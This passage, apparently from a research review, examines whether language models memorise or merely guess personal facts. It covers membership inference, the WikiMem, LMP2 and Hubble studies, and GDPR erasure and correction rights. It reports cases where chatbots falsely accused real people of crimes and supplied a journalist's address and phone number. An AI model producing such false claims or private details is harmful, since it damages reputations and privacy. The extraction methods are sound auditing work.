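Even the mGPT results include a few hits at low overlap. Luo and colleagues write that the models produced phone numbers only at high overlap, but their figures for the largest model include an English phone number at 0.20 and a Swedish one at 0.33, as well as a Belarusian email address at 0. These are the study's best candidates for recall. Models can store strings that nobody could guess, as *Hubble* found with random identifiers inserted into training data, although the models did not produce them from a name alone.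 The mGPT study is therefore good evidence that recall was rare in those models under a single greedy attempt, but it does not show how common recall is in larger models or for people whose details appear many times.

### Invented people and false answers

A tester can ask the same question about someone who doesn't exist. If a model calls an invented Karin Lindqvist Swedish as readily as it does Maria, the surname explains the answer. The comparison rules out guesses based on the name or the question's wording, provided that the invented names are as ordinary as the real ones, but the model could still be confusing Maria with another real woman of the same name. In a cruder version of this test, Lehman and colleagues deleted patients' names from the input, and their classifier's score went up.

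Another option is to keep the person and change the answer. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) does this with Wikidata, a publicly editable database. The paper covers 243 kinds of fact about people, such as occupation, and provides 100 randomly chosen false values for each. The tester puts the true and false values into the same probe sentences and checks whether the model gives the true one a higher probability. If it does, easy wording alone can't be the reason, because the false sentences have the same wording.

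A model can still pass by guessing well, since "Swedish" would rank above most other nationalities for anyone called Lindqvist. The dataset also puts up to four other facts before the probe sentence to identify the person. If those facts include Maria's birth in Uppsala, guessing becomes even easier.

False answers are better for telling recall from guessing when they fit the person about as well as the true one. *Hubble* uses rules to build false email addresses that share most of their characters with the real one. On biographies repeated many times in training, the 8-billion-parameter model with the longer training run still chose the right address from 15 candidates 86% of the time, compared with about 7% for picking at random. Overlap with the person's name can't explain much of that difference, because the false addresses had similar overlap.

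### Models that never saw the data

Zhou and colleagues used this kind of control when they compared GPT-J with OPT and Llama. The *Hubble* models allow a closer comparison because they come in pairs that differ only in whether the training data included the inserted texts.

Simply comparing such twins still overstates recall. The models with insertions gave a higher likelihood than their twins even to uninserted biographies, because they had learned the template that all the biographies follow. To allow for this, *Hubble* chose at random which biographies to insert and how many times, from none to 256. A tester can therefore compare inserted and uninserted biographies within one model. Both groups have similar names and the same template, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from training on the inserted text.

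This is the cleanest of the controls, but someone has to plan the experiment before training starts. Outsiders can't apply it to a commercial chatbot, and even the company that trained the chatbot can't apply it to people whose data is already in the model.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, the tester computes a score for a text, usually from the probability the model assigns to it, and counts the text as part of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The strongest versions compare the model with "reference models" the tester has trained with and without the text. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor with access to only one deployed model can't make this comparison.

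In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how well the strong versions work when the tester has plenty of computing power. They trained over 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web text. About half of the reference models had therefore seen any given passage, so the team could check whether the target model's loss on it was more like that of the models that had seen it or that of the models that hadn't. The AUC, where 0.5 is again random guessing, stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data. Luo and colleagues tried eight tests that need less computing power on passages containing email addresses and got average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60.

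The tests work better on repeated text. With the largest *Hubble* model, the best of four tests scored 0.571 on biographies that had appeared once, 0.897 on those that had appeared 16 times and 1.0 on those that had appeared 64 times. A near-random result for typical passages therefore should not reassure someone whose details are on dozens of pages.

Even when a test correctly finds that a passage was in the training data, the model may not be able to supply the fact in it. Of the 1,000 passages that Hayes and colleagues' test flagged most confidently, 713 had been in the training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest of the 713, a tester would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting those 50 tokens. Conversely, a test might correctly show that the sailing club's newsletter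 was not in the training data, even though the model had learned Maria's address from another page.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises the more basic objection that a convincing test needs a known false positive rate. Finding that rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved if it hadn't been trained on the text, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to find out. Some researchers have instead used texts written after the training data ended as examples of texts the model wasn't trained on, but newer texts differ in topic and style, so the test may detect their age instead.

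### Ranking a random string

Zhang and colleagues describe a test that avoids the problem for strings that someone chose at random. Suppose a computer picked the digits in ml4471 from the 10,000 possibilities. The tester computes the model's loss for the address with each possible set of digits and finds the rank of the true one. However strange the model's preferences are, only $k$ sets of digits can be in the first $k$ places. If the model's training didn't depend on which digits the computer picked, the chance that the true ones land there is at most

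$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possibilities. If 4471 comes in the top 100, the probability of that happening by luck is at most 1%. Nobody needs to retrain the model or to know what else was in its data.

The independence condition is easy to break. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the other names on the list, because so many web pages discuss him. This is a serious problem for a publisher trying to prove that a company copied a particular text. Maria has less reason to care whether the model learned her address from the newsletter or from a page that quoted it.

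The model might also have stored ml4471 without connecting it to Maria. To check this, a tester could repeat the ranking with other people's names in the prompt and see whether 4471 falls in the ranking. The method works only for random facts, such as account numbers and some email addresses. Maria's profession and home town aren't random, and for facts like these a tester can only make guessing a less likely explanation.

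## What deployed models say about ordinary people, and what those people can demand

Testers can calculate the chance of guessing a random string, but most of what people want to know about each other isn't random. A prospective employer or a nosy neighbour would ask a chatbot what Maria Lindqvist does for a living, or where she comes from. WikiMem and LMP2 measure how strongly a model associates facts like these with a name. WikiMem works on models whose probabilities the tester can read, and LMP2 extends it to commercial models, including those that return only text.

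### How WikiMem scores a fact

*What Should LLMs Forget?* presents WikiMem, a dataset and scoring method designed with erasure requests in mind. Someone who wants a search engine to drop a page can give its web address, but a fact inside a model has no such address, so somebody first has to find out which facts the model links to the person.

As described in the previous section, WikiMem compares the true value with 100 false ones for each of its 243 kinds of fact. It uses 11 wordings: a probe sentence, such as "[name]'s occupation is [value]", and ten paraphrases. For every sentence, the tester records the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the model gives the sentence a higher probability.

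Ranking the values by NLL alone would favour common ones, and "nurse" might beat "dentist" for almost anybody. WikiMem instead scores each value $v$ for a person $h$ by how much the name changes its probability:

$$s(h,v)=\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big]-\alpha\,\mathop{\mathrm{mean}}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is a neutral subject ("This person"), and $\tilde h$ ranges over altered versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The first bracket accounts for what the model expects of people in general, and the second should account for what the look of the name suggests. The weight $\alpha$ is 1.

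Suppose a tester checks Maria's occupation. For "dentist", the NLL is 7.0 with the neutral subject, 4.5 with her name and 6.5 on average with altered names, so the score is (7.0 − 4.5) − (7.0 − 6.5) = 2.0. For "nurse", the NLLs are 4.0, 3.8 and 3.9, so the score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The model assigns "nurse" a higher probability than "dentist" after Maria's name, but "dentist" ranks first because her name changes its probability much more.

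When $\alpha$ is 1, the neutral subject's NLL is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. This leaves the average NLL for the altered names minus the NLL for the real name (6.5 − 4.5 = 2.0). The correction therefore works only to the extent that the altered names preserve the hints in the real one. "Enaj" doesn't suggest a woman the way "Jane" does, so a guess based on the first name could still count as recall.

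*What Should LLMs Forget?* applied the method to 15 open models and 200 people with Wikidata entries, half of them well known and half with little presence on the web. It covered occupation, languages, birthplace, gender and citizenship. A model passed on a fact only if it ranked the true value first in all 11 wordings. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B passed on 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for the well-known group rose above 80%.

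Even the people in the lesser-known group have Wikidata entries, so the 22.4% is probably too high for an ordinary person such as a dentist in Uppsala. Adding other true facts before the probe sentence lowered the scores, possibly because the extra background also made more of the false values plausible to the model. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite for email addresses and phone numbers, where extra details made the missing one easier to get.

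### Adapting the test for chatbots

Most commercial models don't let a tester measure the probability of a ready-made sentence. Some return probabilities only for text they have generated, and others return none. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, avoided this problem by turning each probe into a word-completion task. Their tool, LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), lets people test their own names in a web browser.

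Maria would enter her name, choose from a list of 50 kinds of fact and type in the true answers. The tool cuts each answer to its first two characters and sends the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Maria Lindqvist's occupation is de", with an instruction to return only the corrected last word. It also sends 20 random two-character fragments as decoys. It tries each fragment in five wordings of the sentence, so a fact with one true value takes 5 × 21 = 105 queries.

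The model might complete "de" as "dentist" or "designer", and a decoy such as "mu" as "musician". The tool then ranks the completions by how often each one appears and the probability the model assigns it, giving frequency more weight. If the model gives no probabilities, the tool counts each completion equally but ignores any that the model also gives for "This person". Users see the top answers, each answer's share of the total, and a confidence figure that is high when one answer dominates.

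### A hundred famous names and a hundred invented ones

Staufer and Morehouse first tried the method on 100 public figures and 100 invented names. They tested three small open models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) and five commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A). They scored the answers about the public figures by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of true values it found. Grok-3 scored highest at 0.54, followed by GPT-5 at 0.47, while Ministral scored 0.16.

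Confidence was higher for famous names than for invented ones, though the gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. Confident answers could still be wrong. Models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. Phone number was among the five most accurate kinds of fact for three of the models and among the five least accurate for four others. This wide split probably reflects how the scoring treats answers like "+1" more than which models hold celebrities' phone numbers.

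The best evidence of recall comes from dates of birth, for which at least 83% of GPT-4o's and GPT-5's answers were correct. Staufer and Morehouse put the chance of guessing a full date at less than one in 35,000, but this overstates the result because the prompt already contained the first two digits. The scoring also accepted any answer whose longer words all appeared in the true value, so a correct year alone could pass. Still, nobody can work out a celebrity's year of birth that reliably from a name, and these dates are widely available online.

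### What GPT-4o guessed about 303 Europeans

To test what models say about people who aren't famous, Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 residents of 19 EU countries through Prolific, an online panel. Each person chose three facts to test on GPT-4o and said whether the top answer for each was right. Overall, 45% of the top answers were right, but accuracy varied widely by kind of fact, as this selection shows.

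| Fact | People who chose it | Top answer correct | Fact was online, according to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
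| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

GPT-4o was also right for seven of the eight participants who asked how many people they had killed, but a model can get this right without having read anything about a person, because the answer is zero for almost everyone.

GPT-4o missed all four phone numbers, but that sample is too small to be reassuring. Even if the model could produce half of all phone numbers, it would miss all four about one time in 16. The date of birth result is more informative. Only two of the 44 people who tried it got a correct answer, even though the tool had supplied the first two digits.

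### Recall, inference and the first two letters

GPT-4o's answers about these people are hard to explain as recall of web pages, because it did not do best on the facts that were online. Occupation was online for 83% of the people who tested it, and GPT-4o got it right for 7%, while eye colour was online for 33% and GPT-4o got it right for 72%. The format explains some of the gap, since LMP2 often cuts longer answers to one word and many job titles have several.

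Staufer and Morehouse point to a comparison that suggests GPT-4o recalled some facts about participants. It answered correctly 60.8% of the time when participants had seen or posted the fact online, and 32.2% otherwise. However, participants were especially likely to say that easily guessed facts, such as their gender, were online. If GPT-4o had guessed each kind of fact equally well whether or not it was online, a rough estimate from the study's counts puts the two rates at about 54% and 38%. The mix of facts would therefore account for about 16 of the 29 points between the observed rates, and recall may explain some of the rest.

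The results for names also suggest inference rather than recall. A rare name usually belongs to one person, so a model that had stored facts about individuals should be more accurate for rare names than for common ones, whose owners it might confuse. But participants who called their name rare got correct answers 45.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for those who called it common. Accuracy differed more by whether participants thought their name revealed a national or cultural background. Those who thought it did got correct answers 50.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. Inference would produce this difference, because someone called Lindqvist probably speaks Swedish and is more likely than average to have blue eyes.

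Staufer and Morehouse reply that GPT-4o also did well on less common traits. A model that always gave the most common eye colour, brown, would be wrong about every blue-eyed participant, yet GPT-4o was mostly right about them too. They call this analysis exploratory and accept that clues in the names may have contributed.

The fragments weaken this reply considerably. A blue-eyed participant types "blue", so the model receives "bl" five times and can't answer "brown" without ignoring the letters. The decoys don't offset this, because LMP2 builds them from a vowel and a consonant or from two vowels, so "br" for brown and "gr" for green never appear. The same goes for blond, black and brown hair. A model with no information about the participant would have good reason to answer "blue".

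The comparison with the neutral subject should remove some of this advantage, since "This person" with "bl" would also produce "blue". But the ranking depends more on how often an answer appears than on its corrected probability. In a check on the famous people, Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of decoys from none to 50, and the share of facts that counted as memorized stayed between 53% and 54%, so the decoys evidently did not make the test much harder.

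The fragments can't explain everything, because some answers were wrong even when the fragments should have made them easy. Only one of 17 people got a correct answer for handedness, even though "ri" and "le" should be enough to tell right from left. A simple control for the fragments' effect would be to have blue-eyed participants enter "brown" as their true eye colour. If GPT-4o then answered "brown", the answer would have come from the fragment.

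In the follow-up *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model is recalling a fact, inferring it or giving a population average. They also clarify that the two-character fragments, which some readers took for a privacy safeguard, are only a way of getting an answer out of a chat model. The company that runs the model still receives the user's name and the start of each true answer.

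On this evidence, GPT-4o recalls facts about famous people and mostly guesses about everyone else. Staufer and Morehouse argue that the difference matters little to the person, because a model that regularly attaches a sexual orientation to somebody's name can harm that person whether or not it has read about them. That is a fair point about harm, but the remedy depends on whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it. If GPT-4o calls Maria heterosexual because most people are, there is no stored fact about her to delete.

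### Few complaints, but a wish for control

The participants were not very upset by the outputs. They considered 4% of them a privacy violation, were unsure about 9% and saw no violation in the remaining 87%. Even among correct outputs, they considered only 5% a violation. When asked how they felt about an output, 68% said "neutral". Yet 72% said they would want popular language models to erase or correct personal data the models generate about them.

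What people chose to test helps explain the gap between these answers. In a separate survey, 155 EU residents were most concerned about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions. Fewer than 3% of those who used the tool chose phone number or medical condition, while many chose gender and eye colour, so the 4% is a reaction to mostly harmless facts. The 72% said yes to a hypothetical question about any personal data, shortly after reading an explanation of the right to be forgotten, and saying yes took no effort. Their answers show that people want a say, but not how many would file a request.

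### Newer models and web search

None of the eight models is still a leading model, and Staufer and Morehouse queried the commercial ones through developer interfaces, which have fewer safety filters than the consumer apps. An equivalent test of the assistants people use in late 2026 would also have to account for web search. *Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, notes that a personal detail in an answer may come from the user's prompt, an internet search or the model, and that most lawyers and regulators don't distinguish between these sources.

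The closest thing to such a test, *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026), starts from a request for a recommendation rather than from a particular person. Żatuchin asked four assistants with web search (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar Pro and Grok 4.5) to recommend an estate agent, car salesperson or insurance broker in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states. They named an individual in at least 25.8% of 2,400 answers, with Grok at 38.0% and Gemini at 9.3%. Żatuchin had also compiled a list of 939 such professionals from LinkedIn, and the answers named only 26 of them.

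Assistants therefore bring up private professionals whom the user hasn't mentioned. But Żatuchin counted names and did not check what the assistants wrote about those people, so the study doesn't show how much an assistant would reveal about someone like Maria.

A tester can easily mistake the source of an answer. Żatuchin's first 600 queries to OpenAI's model ran without web search, because the interface didn't support it for that model and gave no warning. Żatuchin had to repeat them all. In the second run, 22.8% of that model's answers still cited no web page, but nearly all of those were clarifying questions, such as which Dublin the user meant.

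### False statements about real people

In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot answered questions about Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who reports on trials, with the claim that he had confessed in court to child abuse. It also described him as a con man who preyed on widows, and supplied his home address and phone number. Magnussen and Böhme explain in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that the crimes came from cases he had covered.

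His name appeared near those crimes in many articles, so Shao and colleagues' Association Easiness Score would rate the link as easy. The score doesn't account for who did what to whom. Copilot also searches the web, so the mix-up could have happened when it summarized the pages it found. A recall test would have counted these answers as misses, just as it would a wrong middle initial.

Magnussen and Böhme think privacy researchers have neglected such errors. They checked several widely cited surveys of privacy in language models, and none discussed whether personal data is accurate. They sort the errors by what the model gets wrong, such as a person's role, identity or family relations, or when or where an event happened. A model may invent something, merge two people with the same name, or repeat something that used to be true.

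When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he had killed two of his sons, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. He has never been accused of any such crime. The story looks invented, but the BBC reported that he noticed it had the age gap between his children roughly right. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the answer also had his home town and the number and sex of his children right, and that nobody knows where those details came from.

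The correct details about Holmen may have come from a web page in the training data, but they are also broad enough to be a lucky guess. Many people ask chatbots about themselves, and an answer that mixes a real family with an invented murder is more likely to make the news than one that is wrong in every detail. Wherever the correct details came from, they made matters worse for Holmen, because a reader who recognized them would be more inclined to believe the rest.

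The false story stopped appearing after an update. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* links the change to ChatGPT searching the internet when someone asks about a person. Holmen still worried that the model might have retained the false information. 
Search doesn't rule this out, because it gives the model better text to work from without changing the model's parameters.

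### Blocking a name

Microsoft responded to Bernklau's complaint with an output filter that stopped Copilot from using his name at all. This ended the accusations but also hid everything true about him. Magnussen and Böhme point out that readers and potential employers who search through a chatbot may no longer find a journalist's work. They regard such filters as a quick fix that leaves the problem in the model, and suspect that companies use them to avoid responsibility. A filter that matches only a name would also affect everyone else who shares it, which would be a serious flaw for common names like Maria Lindqvist or John Smith.

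*Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025) is more sympathetic to filters. Pesch, a law professor, rejects the claim that developers can't remove data from a trained model, and says that removal is usually just laborious. But unlearning one person's data may make it easier to extract what remains about other people, so a filter could sometimes serve everyone better. Both positions are reasonable if the filter is narrow. A filter that blocked the false accusation but not Bernklau's articles would have met most of the objections to the one he got.

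### Whether a model holds personal data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company for access to their personal data, have mistakes corrected and, on certain grounds, have the data erased. Companies normally have a month to respond, which they can extend by two more. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. Maria can use these rights for her account details and saved chats, but deleting a chatbot's "memories" of her conversations doesn't change anything the model learned in training.

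Whether Maria's rights extend to the model itself depends on whether a model contains personal data. In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), Hamburg's data protection regulator, the HmbBfDI, argued that it doesn't. The regulator reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and learns numerical relationships between them, so it contains no record about Maria that anyone could look up. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people can demand access, correction or deletion only for an AI system's inputs and outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published discussion paper on the nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. Training a model unlawfully would not make it unlawful to use the finished model either. Denmark's regulator also took the view that models hold no personal data.

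Whether someone can get an email address out of a model matters more to its owner than how the model stores it. Training does turn text into tokens and numbers, but Huang and colleagues still got GPT-Neo to complete a few email addresses that nobody could have worked out from the owners' names.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Under the opinion, developers have to assess whether anyone could extract personal data from a model by means that people are reasonably likely to use.

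The details of measurement are legally important. GPT-J's hit rate for email addresses depended heavily on the wording and the number of attempts, so somebody has to decide how many attempts are reasonably likely. *What Should LLMs Forget?* suggests that counting a fact if any one of 11 wordings works may fit the legal test better than requiring all 11 to succeed. With Llama 3.1 8B, the looser rule raised the rate for well-known people from 38.8% to over 80%.

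Pesch thinks that any publicly available general-purpose model meets the test for personal data, since researchers keep extracting such data from these models, often with a simple question starting "Who is". She allows that a model could count as anonymous if it was unlikely that anyone could be identified from it, and she expects far less risk from tools such as a transcription feature in a messaging app. But her argument holds even if the only identifiable people are famous, so it would bring a model under the GDPR without showing that the model holds anything about Maria. If Maria asked for erasure, she and the company would still have to work out what there was to erase.

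The Hamburg regulator may have abandoned its 2024 view that models hold no personal data. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that it expressly did so at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. The regulator's paper is still the clearest argument for that view.

The Cologne case concerned whether Meta could train AI on people's posts. Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA* reports that the Higher Regional Court ruled in Meta's favour on 23 May 2025, and that Meta began using public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults four days later. Pesch criticizes the judges for relying on mere assertions when they weighed the two sides' interests. The ruling doesn't establish how people can have a fact removed from a model after training.

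German federal officials also start from the training data. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) presents the results of a consultation by the federal regulator. Bortnikov and Gosten consider it very hard to remove all personal data from collections as large as the 15 trillion tokens behind one of Meta's Llama 3 models, so they say one should assume, in case of doubt, that some remains. But a model doesn't necessarily retain the personal data it was trained on, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that models may often fail to retain most people's contact details.

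### Complaints so far

People who have tried to use these rights have waited a long time. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) describes a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying correction was not possible. The complainant's lawyers at noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, asked the Austrian regulator to investigate.

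Another person complained about OpenAI to the Dutch regulator in October 2023. The regulator passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) closed it in May 2025 under the amicable settlement procedure. A settlement can help the person who complained, but it doesn't establish what anyone else can demand.

noyb (2025) filed Holmen's case with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025 under the GDPR's accuracy requirement. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to stop producing such results. The Irish commission has since taken the lead, and noyb lists the case as still pending after a year and eight months. The Cross-Border Data Forum, which publishes analysis of international data law, found that only one European regulator had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's first months. It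 suggests that OpenAI's move to Ireland in February 2024 may have removed pending cases from the other regulators' jurisdiction.

Lawyers disagree about whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen argued that it depends on whether the statement comes across as fact or fiction. By that standard, Holmen should have a strong case, because ChatGPT presented the invented murder as fact and identified him by his full name.

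Staufer and Morehouse propose instead to treat what a model consistently produces about someone as personal data, whether or not it is true, and to exclude answers that change from one query to the next. Companies would then not have to correct every random guess. But someone in Holmen's position could have nothing to demand if the accusation appeared only once, even though a single reader could be enough to do the damage. In their follow-up, Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent answers can still harm people.

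Either way, a complainant has to prove what the model wrote, and the next user may get a different answer. A data protection lawyer who advised on LMP2 recommended recording the date, the exact model version, the prompts, the number of queries and how often the model gave the same answer. It would help Maria to save all of this before she complains, because an update could remove both the problem and the evidence of it.

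The law may also change before regulators decide these cases. noyb's *AI* (2026) describes a leaked proposal in the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate new laws, that would make it generally lawful to use personal data "in the context of AI". noyb is campaigning against the proposal and describes it in the starkest terms. One ground for demanding erasure under the GDPR is that a company has used the data unlawfully. If training on personal data became lawful by default, people like Maria would find that ground much harder to rely on.

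## How model size, repetition and wording change what is retained

Whether a model retains details about a person depends on the model's size, how often those details appeared in its training data, and how the pages mentioning the person were worded. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can vary these factors in it, so researchers compare open models of different sizes or train new ones on text that includes invented people.

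### Larger Pythia models reproduced more

Subramani and colleagues found rates of 2.7% (13 of 483 items) for the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 13.6% (66 of 483) for the one with 6.9 billion. The prompt was up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item. Email addresses accounted for most of the increase.

| Parameters | Emails reproduced (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 142) |
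|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 410 million | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.4 billion | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 6 |

Phone numbers show no clear trend, and the counts for emails and IP addresses are the same in the last two rows. The sample is too small to show that memorization had levelled off, but these unchanged counts are a reason not to extend the earlier trend to a model a hundred times larger.

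All the Pythia models trained on the same text, so the data can't explain the differences between sizes. Some of the increase could still come from better guessing, because a larger model is better at working out an address from a name or company in the preceding text. Subramani and colleagues did not measure cue overlap.

A study like this also can't explain why a model reproduces one address and not another. The addresses that appear on the most pages may be short or follow a simple pattern, and any of these could make them easier to reproduce. To separate the effects, researchers have to choose at random, before training, how often each text appears in the training data.

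### Planting invented people in the training data

*Hubble* did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. Each of the four combinations also has a matching model trained without the planted text.

The team generated the biographies from a template. Each one gives an invented person's name, nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address and occupation, and a random 32-character identifier. The team drew the names, birthplaces and universities to fit the nationality, using a database of real people as a guide. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and inserted the copies between ordinary documents.

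To keep the counts accurate, the team removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted texts. These texts also included book passages, chats and exam questions, and made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The models with planted text did as well on general tests as matching models without it. The team also trained three models on one category of planted text each. These behaved like the model trained on all the categories, so the categories apparently didn't interfere with each other much.

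### From a full biography to a bare name

If Maria were one of these invented people, her biography would begin by saying that she is from Sweden and was born in Uppsala, and would then name her university. A tester who wanted the university could give the model any of four cues:

- the whole biography with only the university missing
- everything in the biography up to the university
- her name and nationality
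- her name

The tester either compares the probabilities of several candidate answers, usually ten, or has the model write the answer. The first cue works only with candidates, because the model writes from left to right and can't use the text after the gap when it writes the answer.

With the fullest cues, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate on biographies that appeared just 16 times in training. Its accuracy was much lower when it was given only a name, and lower still when it had to write the answer instead of choosing one.

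Given a name and nationality, the models were less accurate on facts that came later in the biography, where the prompt had less in common with the training text. Even for heavily repeated biographies, they chose the right occupation less than half the time from this cue, although they were nearly perfect on most other facts.

By contrast, the models could write email addresses accurately from every cue. This may be partly because the addresses were guessable. The one in the paper's sample biography is just the person's first name at Gmail, which a model could produce without having stored it.

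The random identifier is the clearest case of a fact that the models had stored but didn't reveal when given only a name. They could write it when given the whole biography up to that point, but the name alone produced only a generic sentence. Similarly, a model might store Maria's real address, ml4471@example.com, and still not produce it for someone who knows only her name.

Even the name-only prompts reused the template's sentences. By the strict definition, that isn't association, because an outsider wouldn't know that the training text said "is an alumni of". Someone asking these models about Maria in their own words might therefore get less information than the name-only tests produced.

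### How many copies it takes

Membership inference measures the effect of model size and repetition more finely. The table gives the best AUC from four tests for distinguishing biographies in the models' training data from those the team left out.

| Copies in training | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion, no planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 0.686 | 0.503 |
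| 16 | 0.715 | 0.897 | 0.523 |
| 64 | 0.947 | 1.0 | 0.505 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.516 |

All three models trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column shows a control model that was not trained on any of the biographies, and its scores are close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The larger model, which has about seven times as many parameters, needs about a quarter as many copies to match the smaller model's score, until the scores reach the maximum. For example, it scores 0.686 with 4 copies, while the smaller model scores 0.715 with 16. Two sizes are not enough to establish a rule, but they suggest that a larger model would store facts about people who appear less often.

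The number of copies a model seems to need also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens showed measurable changes in its probabilities for Wikipedia passages at 4 copies, but didn't begin to write the passages out word for word until 16. The shape of the network also mattered. Of three models with about a billion parameters each, the one with the most layers memorized slightly more than the others.

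The effect of repetition is harder to study in text that researchers didn't plant. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used verified counts of how often sentences occurred in the training data of OLMo-2 1B, an open model. One test compared sentences the model had seen with 115 it hadn't, most of which were real sentences with one word changed. The score was 0.60 and didn't rise with repetition, and the group of sentences repeated least scored highest.

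This doesn't refute the results from planted text. Sentences that people often copy differ from those they rarely copy, and random assignment removes that difference. OLMo-2 1B also trained on 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as the larger corpus in the planted-text experiments, so the same number of copies made up a much smaller share of its training data.

### A bigger corpus, or an earlier place in it

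*Hubble* planted the same texts in a 100-billion-token corpus and a 500-billion-token corpus, so a biography with 16 copies made up one-fifth as large a share of the larger one. In nearly all the tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when models were trained on the larger corpus. *Hubble* therefore recommends diluting sensitive data by training on more text.

That works only if the extra text doesn't mention the same people. The team held the number of copies fixed, but a company usually gets more text by collecting more of the web. It might pick up the website of Maria's clinic, a directory of dentists and two archived copies of the sailing newsletter. If mentions of her grow as fast as the corpus, they still make up the same share of it.

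The team also tested whether memorization depends on when a text appears in training. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters, planting the texts in only one half or one quarter of each training run. The finished model showed no sign of having memorized texts that appeared only in the first quarter. A model memorized more when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout the run.

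Checks during training showed that the model's memory of texts planted 256 times improved as it saw more copies, peaked after the last one, and then faded as it trained on other data. The model retained the texts planted late in training even though each adjustment to it was smaller by then.

On this evidence, a developer who has to train on court records should put them near the beginning of training. But the developer can only move personal data that it has found, and Maria's newsletter is hard to spot among billions of pages. The experiment also covered only models with 1 billion parameters, and larger models might forget less. If the pattern holds for them, fine-tuning is a bad place for personal data, because it comes last.

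### Linking a description to a username

In the tests so far, the training text stated the fact that the tester wanted. The team also tested whether a model could link a person to a description it had never read. They added conversations from PersonaChat to the training data. In this collection, paid participants chatted while playing characters described in a few lines. The team gave each character a random username and left out the descriptions, but a character described as disliking country music might mention that in the chat.

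The models did little better than chance (10%) at picking the right description out of ten when given a username. They did better at picking the right username out of ten when given a description, reaching 34% at best. That result came from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, on chats it had seen 64 times.

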